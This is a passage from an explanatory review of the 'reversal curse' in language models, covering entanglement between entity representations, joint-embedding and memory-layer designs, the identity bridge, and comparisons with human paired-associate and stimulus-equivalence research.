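The paper attributes the reversal curse partly to inconsistency, meaning that a model represents an entity one way when it reads the name and another way when it has to predict it. The model reads "Tom Smith" in its lower layers but forms "Tom Smith" as an answer in its upper layers, and ordinary training doesn't force the two representations to match. The model may therefore be unable to use what it learned about Smith as an answer when a question starts with his name.

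Entanglement is the opposite problem, in which learning about one entity also changes the representation of another. Suppose a layer forms the vector **a** for one entity and **b** for another, from hidden units whose activity is **α** for the first name and **β** for the second. A training step then changes **a** by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

where L is the error that training tries to reduce and η is the size of the step. The first term moves **a** in the direction that reduces the error for this entity. The second adds the change that the other entity needs, in proportion to α·β, which measures how much the activity for the two names overlaps.

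For example, if "Anna Miller" activates the first and second of three hidden units, and "Anna Fischer" the second and third, all with strength 1, then ‖α‖² is 2 and α·β is 1. Anna Miller's vector therefore receives Anna Fischer's correction at half the weight of its own. If the names shared no unit, the second term would be zero.

The formula covers one layer and treats the hidden activity as fixed during the step. The researchers expect the distortions to add up over many layers.

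The name "David Guetta" may share more active units with the names of other Davids than with "Jack Back", his pseudonym. If so, training a model on a new fact about Guetta would affect its answers about those other people more than its answers about Jack Back.

### Predicting concepts instead of names

To deal with inconsistency, the researchers used a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), a design proposed by the computer scientist Yann LeCun. The network's recognition module turns a name into a vector for the entity. Its semantic module uses this vector and the relation to predict the vector for the answer. Training moves the prediction closer to the vector the recognition module produces for the correct name and away from the vectors for other entities. The entity therefore has the same representation whether it appears in the question or as the answer.

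This design could reverse facts even with two-token names, but it did worse in deeper networks. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, averaged over three runs.

| Semantic layers per recognition layer | 1 recognition layer | 2 recognition layers | 3 recognition layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| 6 | 0.573 | 0.402 | 0.230 |

Performance also fell when more entities shared each part of a name. When 20 entities shared each token instead of 10, some deeper networks dropped to nearly zero. The researchers expected entanglement to cause both results. Wider layers, which leave more room to keep names apart, helped a little.

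A memory layer helped far more. It has a very large number of hidden units but activates only a few for each name, so different names can share none and α·β can fall to zero. A recognition module with two wide ordinary layers had almost as many weights (61.1 million compared with 61.4 million), so the number of weights doesn't explain the advantage. But models that had a memory layer and still predicted names token by token failed to reverse facts, so the paper treats inconsistency as the main obstacle.

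The researchers also used the full design for arithmetic. If a model learns that X is 5, Y is 3 and X plus Y equals Z, it can work out 8, but to store the result it has to connect 8 back to Z. The new design could chain such steps through problems with up to about 6,500 facts. On sets of 20 problems, it outperformed o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two 2025 models that had all the facts in their prompts, but it had the advantage of training on this kind of arithmetic.

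The paper doesn't test whether the two directions of a fact change together after an edit. Its design makes a single record for both directions more likely, because learning a fact adjusts the vectors of both entities, and a reversed question starts from one of those vectors.

The formula also explains the researchers' warning that the memory layer would hinder learning where there are synonyms, because the layer assumes that each name stands for a different entity. If "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" activate separate units, a fact learned under one name doesn't move the vector for the other. A sentence equating the names could bring their vectors together, but the next new fact would again change only one of them. Two people called David Guetta would have to share a vector. The names alone don't determine whether a model should keep vectors apart, as with the two Annas, or bring them together,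 as with Guetta's names.

### How the identity bridge compares

Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude in part that a model has to practise predicting A from B before it can answer the reversed question, but the identity bridge is evidence against this. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Llama-3.2-1B never had to predict a wife from her husband's name, yet it answered about half of these questions correctly. The models with one embedding per entity also succeeded without such practice on the facts in the test. The requirement is therefore not general, though it may hold for the models that Coda-Forno and colleagues trained.

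The bridge results partly support the emphasis on names, since accuracy fell as names got longer. But accuracy was still about 50% with two-token names, while *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* reports 0.0% for names of that length. The names were probably in Llama's original training data, and it had to learn only 100 couples, whereas the other models learned tens of thousands of entities with overlapping names from scratch. Longer names seem to make reversal harder but not impossible.

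Even when the bridge works, the model stores two entries according to the bridge's own theory, with the forward and reversed facts in different blocks of the weight matrix. The two directions are connected during training but are separate numbers afterwards, so editing only the link from Alice to Bob would leave the link from Bob to Alice unchanged.

Further training might update both, since the preference for a small nuclear norm would still apply. The paper doesn't test this, but it could be tested with the method that Kim, Kim and colleagues used on their families. Researchers could train Llama with the bridge, teach it that Alice has a new husband, and ask it who his wife is.

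## Do people do better?

Researchers who study the reversal curse usually assume that people don't have it. Berglund and colleagues do so in their example of Valentina Tereshkova, and Golovneva and colleagues write that a child can learn to reverse facts from a few examples in both directions. Neither group tested any people. Psychologists have tested people since the 19th century and have long argued over whether human memory holds one entry for a pair of items or a separate entry for each direction.

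### Recalling pairs of words

In paired-associate learning, participants study word pairs such as "journey" and "worship", and later see one word and try to recall the other. A forward test shows the first word, "journey", and a backward test shows the second, "worship".

In the first half of the 20th century, most psychologists thought learning linked a stimulus to a response, so they expected forward recall to be better. In 1962, Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz argued that the training procedure had produced this advantage in the experiments that found it. Participants repeatedly had to say the second word of each pair, so they became better at producing that word whatever the cue. (Gemini 1.5 Flash had a similar bias when it chose names it had practised producing, regardless of the description.) When both words were equally easy to produce, people recalled pairs about equally well in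 both directions. Asch and Ebenholtz concluded that a pair forms a single unit in memory with no preferred direction, a property psychologists call associative symmetry.

Kahana, in *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (2002), explains why equal average recall in both directions doesn't establish that each pair is stored as a single unit. Suppose a participant recalls half of the pairs forwards and half backwards. If each pair forms a single unit, the participant should recall the same half both times. If the two directions are separate links that form independently, the participant should recall a quarter of the pairs in both directions, a quarter in neither, and half in only one.

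Kahana makes the two accounts precise with a simple mathematical memory. It represents the two words as vectors **a** and **b** of length 1, and stores the pair by adding this to a matrix:

M = F baᵀ + R abᵀ

If the words are unrelated, their vectors hardly overlap, so multiplying M by **a** gives roughly F**b** and multiplying it by **b** gives roughly R**a**. F and R are therefore the strengths of the forward and backward links. If R is 0, only forward recall works, as in the one-layer language models trained to predict the next token. The memory has two separate links if F and R vary independently from pair to pair, but it behaves as though it had one if they are always equal. *An Autoassociative Neural Network Model of Paired-Associate Learning* describes the case of equal strengths as a single stored pattern made up of A and B.

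Kahana tested every pair twice to find out which account fits people. Fifteen students studied lists of 12 noun pairs, which they read aloud from left to right. Each pair appeared one, three or five times, for two seconds each time. Kahana tested half of the pairs in the same direction both times and the other half in opposite directions. On the first test, the students recalled 56.9% of the pairs when tested forwards and 56.5% when tested backwards.

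Kahana then measured how well success on one test predicted success on the other. He used Yule's Q, a measure of association that is 0 when two outcomes are unrelated and has a maximum of 1. Q averaged 0.88 for pairs tested twice in the same direction and 0.91 for pairs tested once in each direction. Forward recall predicted backward recall as well as it predicted a second forward recall. If the links had been independent, Q should have been much lower for the pairs that switched direction.

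This is good evidence against independent links, but it doesn't quite prove that there is only one. Aenugu and Huber warn that differences between participants and between word pairs can create an appearance of symmetry. Kahana calculated Q for each student separately, which deals with differences between students. But a student who concentrated on only some pairs might recall those in both directions and the rest in neither, even with separate links. Both averages were also close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference to show.

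A more direct test is to practise one direction and see whether the other improves, much as researchers edit a fact in a language model in one direction and test it in the other. In *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically*, Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had thirty students study 30 unrelated pairs, such as "water" and "bus", and 30 related pairs, such as "bird" and "flock". The students then took six rounds of tests on every pair, switching direction each round and seeing the right answer after each attempt. The table shows how accuracy changed over the first three rounds, in percentage points.

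| | Unrelated pairs | Related pairs |
|---|---|---|
| From round 1 to round 2 (direction changes) | +24 | +3 |
| From round 2 to round 3 (direction changes back) | +8 | +9 |

The 3-point change was not statistically significant. For related pairs, practice in one direction seems to have helped only when that direction was repeated, and an earlier experiment with different words showed the same pattern. Popov and colleagues conclude that people store an unrelated pair as one two-way link and a related pair as two links that practice can strengthen separately. One of their explanations is that the relation changes with direction. For example, a teacher works in a school, whereas a school is a workplace for teachers.

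Facts about composers and their works, or parents and their children, look more like the related pairs. If people keep two entries for such facts, then the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues think language models form don't by themselves show that models do worse than people. People do seem to form the second entry more easily than models. After studying the related pairs once, the students did about as well in the backward round as in the forward round before it. Guessing may have helped them, since "flock" is an easy guess for "bird", but it can't explain Kahana's results with unrelated nouns.

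### Sequences that run one way

People recall longer sequences better in the order they learned them. Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists*, found a forward advantage when people learned three words together instead of two, and also when they learned longer lists. When people recall a list in any order they like, they are about twice as likely to go on to the next word on the list as to the previous one.

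Berglund and colleagues mention the alphabet and poems, which people recite more slowly backwards. Golovneva and colleagues illustrate the reversal curse with song lyrics, where capable models could supply the next line but not the previous one. Lyrics seem a poor example of something people do better. Someone asked for the previous line of a familiar song may need to start earlier and sing up to it. This resembles how some reasoning models try candidate answers and check each one in the trained direction.

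Even with word pairs, practising recall in one direction does little to speed up recall in the other. Kahana describes an experiment by Waugh (1970) in which participants who already knew a list of pairs recalled them forwards 15 times and then backwards 15 times. They got faster over the first five or six forward rounds, but slowed down almost to their original speed when the direction changed. Waugh suggested that the memory was still symmetrical and that only the skill of recalling it had become one-way.

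But her participants could still recall the pairs backwards. GPT-3 could not do this with the invented celebrities, and Berglund and colleagues know of no ordering effect this stark in people.

### Links that nobody taught

An alias requires more than recalling a pair in both directions, because a person also has to carry over what they know from one name to the other. The psychologist Murray Sidman developed a test that comes close to this. Suppose a teacher shows a learner the name "Jack Back" and rewards her for choosing "David Guetta" from several names. In other trials, he shows her "David Guetta" and rewards her for choosing Guetta's photograph. If A is "Jack Back", B is "David Guetta" and C is the photograph, she has practised only A to B and B to C. The teacher then tests three links that she has never practised:

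- *B to A*, choosing "Jack Back" for "David Guetta", which tests symmetry.
- *A to C*, choosing the photograph for "Jack Back", which tests transitivity.
- *C to A*, choosing "Jack Back" for the photograph, which requires symmetry and transitivity together.

A full test also checks reflexivity, which means matching each item to itself. *Emotional Faces in Symbolic Relations* explains that these criteria come from the mathematical definition of an equivalence relation. A learner who meets them treats A, B and C as interchangeable, which Sidman called stimulus equivalence. The test trials usually have no reward, so the learner can't pick up the new links from the test.

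*Is Reference a Relation of Equivalence or Sameness?* describes the study that started this research. Sidman taught a young man with intellectual disabilities to match 20 spoken words to pictures and to written words. Without further training, the young man could then match the pictures to the written words and vice versa, so 40 trained links had produced 40 new ones.

Other animals readily learn the trained links but rarely show the untrained ones. *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* (Navarro and Wasserman, 2025) reports that Sidman and his colleagues failed to find symmetry in monkeys and baboons in 1982, and that successes in nonhuman animals have been the exception since.

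Research on pigeons has a close parallel in research on language models. In 2005, Frank and Wasserman found that pigeons were more likely to show symmetry if they also practised matching each picture to itself, which is called identity training. Peter Urcuioli later suggested that a pigeon may treat one picture as two different things, depending on whether it is the picture to be matched or one of the options. Identity training would connect the two. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* makes much the same conjecture about names that a model reads and names that it has to predict, and sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" are a kind of identity training. The parallel is limited, because identity training does not readily produce symmetry when pigeons choose between two options, and other experiments have produced symmetry without it.

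The best-known success is a California sea lion named Rio. Ronald Schusterman and David Kastak reported in 1993 that she could form equivalence relations after training with many sets of pictures. Navarro and Wasserman cite this study when they discuss how practice with many examples might help. Such practice did not help the small network that Lampinen and colleagues trained on thousands of reversed facts.

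Rio also matters to a dispute about language. Pauline Horne and C. Fergus Lowe argued in the 1990s that people pass Sidman's tests by naming the items, at least silently. A sea lion that passes them without names is a counterexample, though a single animal is weak evidence about other species. Sidman thought that equivalence came directly from reward training. In his theory, as *Mediated Generalization and Stimulus Equivalence* describes it, everything that takes part in a rewarded trial joins the class, including the learner's response. That makes it hard to explain why pigeons and baboons so often fail the tests.

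Learning words may in turn require a tendency to reverse links, as Imai and colleagues (2021) proposed after comparing chimpanzees with infants who could not yet talk. A child who learns to say "door" when she sees a door also has to think of a door when she hears the word.

### People who reverse too much

Some of the apparent gap between people and other animals may come from how the experiments were run. Chartier and Fagot (2022) reviewed 37 studies of symmetry in people and found flaws in nearly all of them. Most showed the linked items on the screen together, which may itself teach a two-way link, and many gave instructions implying that links work in both directions.

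Navarro and Wasserman tried to avoid these problems with a task in which reversing a link led to mistakes. Twenty people learned, by trial and error, which coloured pattern went with each object and which object went with each pattern. The pairings ran in only one direction, so if the right choice for an object was a certain pattern, the right choice for that pattern was a different object. The first picture disappeared a second before the two options appeared. Participants chose correctly 58% of the time when a reversed link pointed to the wrong option, and 75% of the time when it didn't. Eighteen of the twenty did worse in the first case.

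People reverse links that nobody has taught them to reverse, even when doing so leads them to wrong answers. The same habit would cause errors with relations such as liking, which may not be mutual. Next-token training produces the opposite error, in which models fail to reverse links that do hold in both directions.

These results are hard to compare with a model's, however, because all of Sidman's tests offered options. A person could work forward from each option and never use a backward link, and the same objection applies to the multiple-choice results from Calderon and colleagues. Kahana's backward tests offered no options, so they are better evidence that people can recall in reverse.

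### Rules that people can't state

The participants in these experiments could mostly say what they had learned. Research on implicit learning, in which people pick up a pattern without trying to and find it hard to describe, comes closer to tacit knowledge. In the late 1960s, Arthur Reber had people memorise meaningless strings of letters generated from an artificial grammar, a set of rules for which letters may follow which. He then told them that the strings obeyed rules and asked them to judge whether new strings did too. *Manipulating attentional load in sequence learning through random number generation* summarises such experiments as showing that people judge the new strings better than chance but can say almost nothing about the rules.

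In one experiment that *Unconscious knowledge* cites, participants were right 65% of the time even when they said they were only guessing. Zoltan Dienes and Dianne Berry argued in a 1997 review that implicit knowledge is distinctive because people don't know they have it.

Such knowledge can carry over to new surface forms. According to *Lack of Cross-Modal Effects in Dual-Modality Implicit Statistical Learning*, people who had studied strings of M, R, T, V and X could apparently judge whether strings of N, P, S, W and Z followed the same grammar. Later experiments repeated this and found transfer from one sense to another. The transfer is only partial, though, since people tend to do worse with the new letters than with the old ones.

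*A Dual Simple Recurrent Network Model for Chunking and Abstract Processes* describes a disagreement among psychologists about what carries over. Some think people learn the abstract structure of the grammar. Others think people compare each new string with whole strings or fragments they remember. For example, someone who remembers MTTTV may accept NSSSW because it has the same pattern of repeated letters, without knowing any rule of the grammar.

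On either account, Reber's participants relied on a pattern that remained when the letters changed. Such a pattern is of little help with an alias. Nothing in the name "Jack Back" indicates what David Guetta does for a living, so someone who hears the pseudonym for the first time has to learn whose it is.

### How close the comparison is

GPT-3 did worse than people despite more training on each fact. Kahana's students recalled 33.6% of the pairs backwards after seeing each pair once, for two seconds. GPT-3 trained on thirty paraphrases of each fact about the invented celebrities and could reverse almost none of the facts. Extra practice in one direction would probably not have helped GPT-3, since it tends to make people's recall more one-sided as well.

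The students and the models also relied on different kinds of recall, which makes the comparison less fair to the models. The students took their tests soon after studying, when they could still remember seeing the words together. A fact in a model's prompt resembles this more than a fact in its weights does, and GPT-3 reversed facts in its prompt almost perfectly. A better comparison would use facts that people learned long ago, in one order, and have had no reason to reverse since. The alphabet comes close, but it is a long sequence rather than a fact about a person.

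People can also rehearse a pair in both directions while they study it. Wollen, Fox and Lowry (1970), whose experiment Kahana describes, tried to prevent this by showing each pair for only a second and having participants read it aloud. Partway through learning, the group tested forward remembered more words than the group tested backward. Some of the symmetry in other experiments may therefore come from rehearsal in both directions, which is similar to adding reversed sentences to a model's training text.

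GPT-5, a newer model, had a result that looks more like the human ones than like GPT-3's complete failure. Its gap between directions on Wikipedia facts was 9 percentage points without reasoning, and Kahana reports that when people recall word pairs better in one direction, the difference is typically under 10%. But the materials are too different to say that GPT-5 reverses facts as people do, and it may have seen many of the Wikipedia facts in both orders.

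People probably have their clearest advantage when they notice that two things are the same and can say so. Someone who reads that Jack Back is David Guetta can stop and work out what follows while still learning the name. Next-token training doesn't include this step, although a developer can have a model write out the conclusions and then train it on them. But a person who has heard both names without learning that they belong to one man has no such advantage over Pythia-12B. Reber's participants couldn't state their rules, so they couldn't apply them on purpose.
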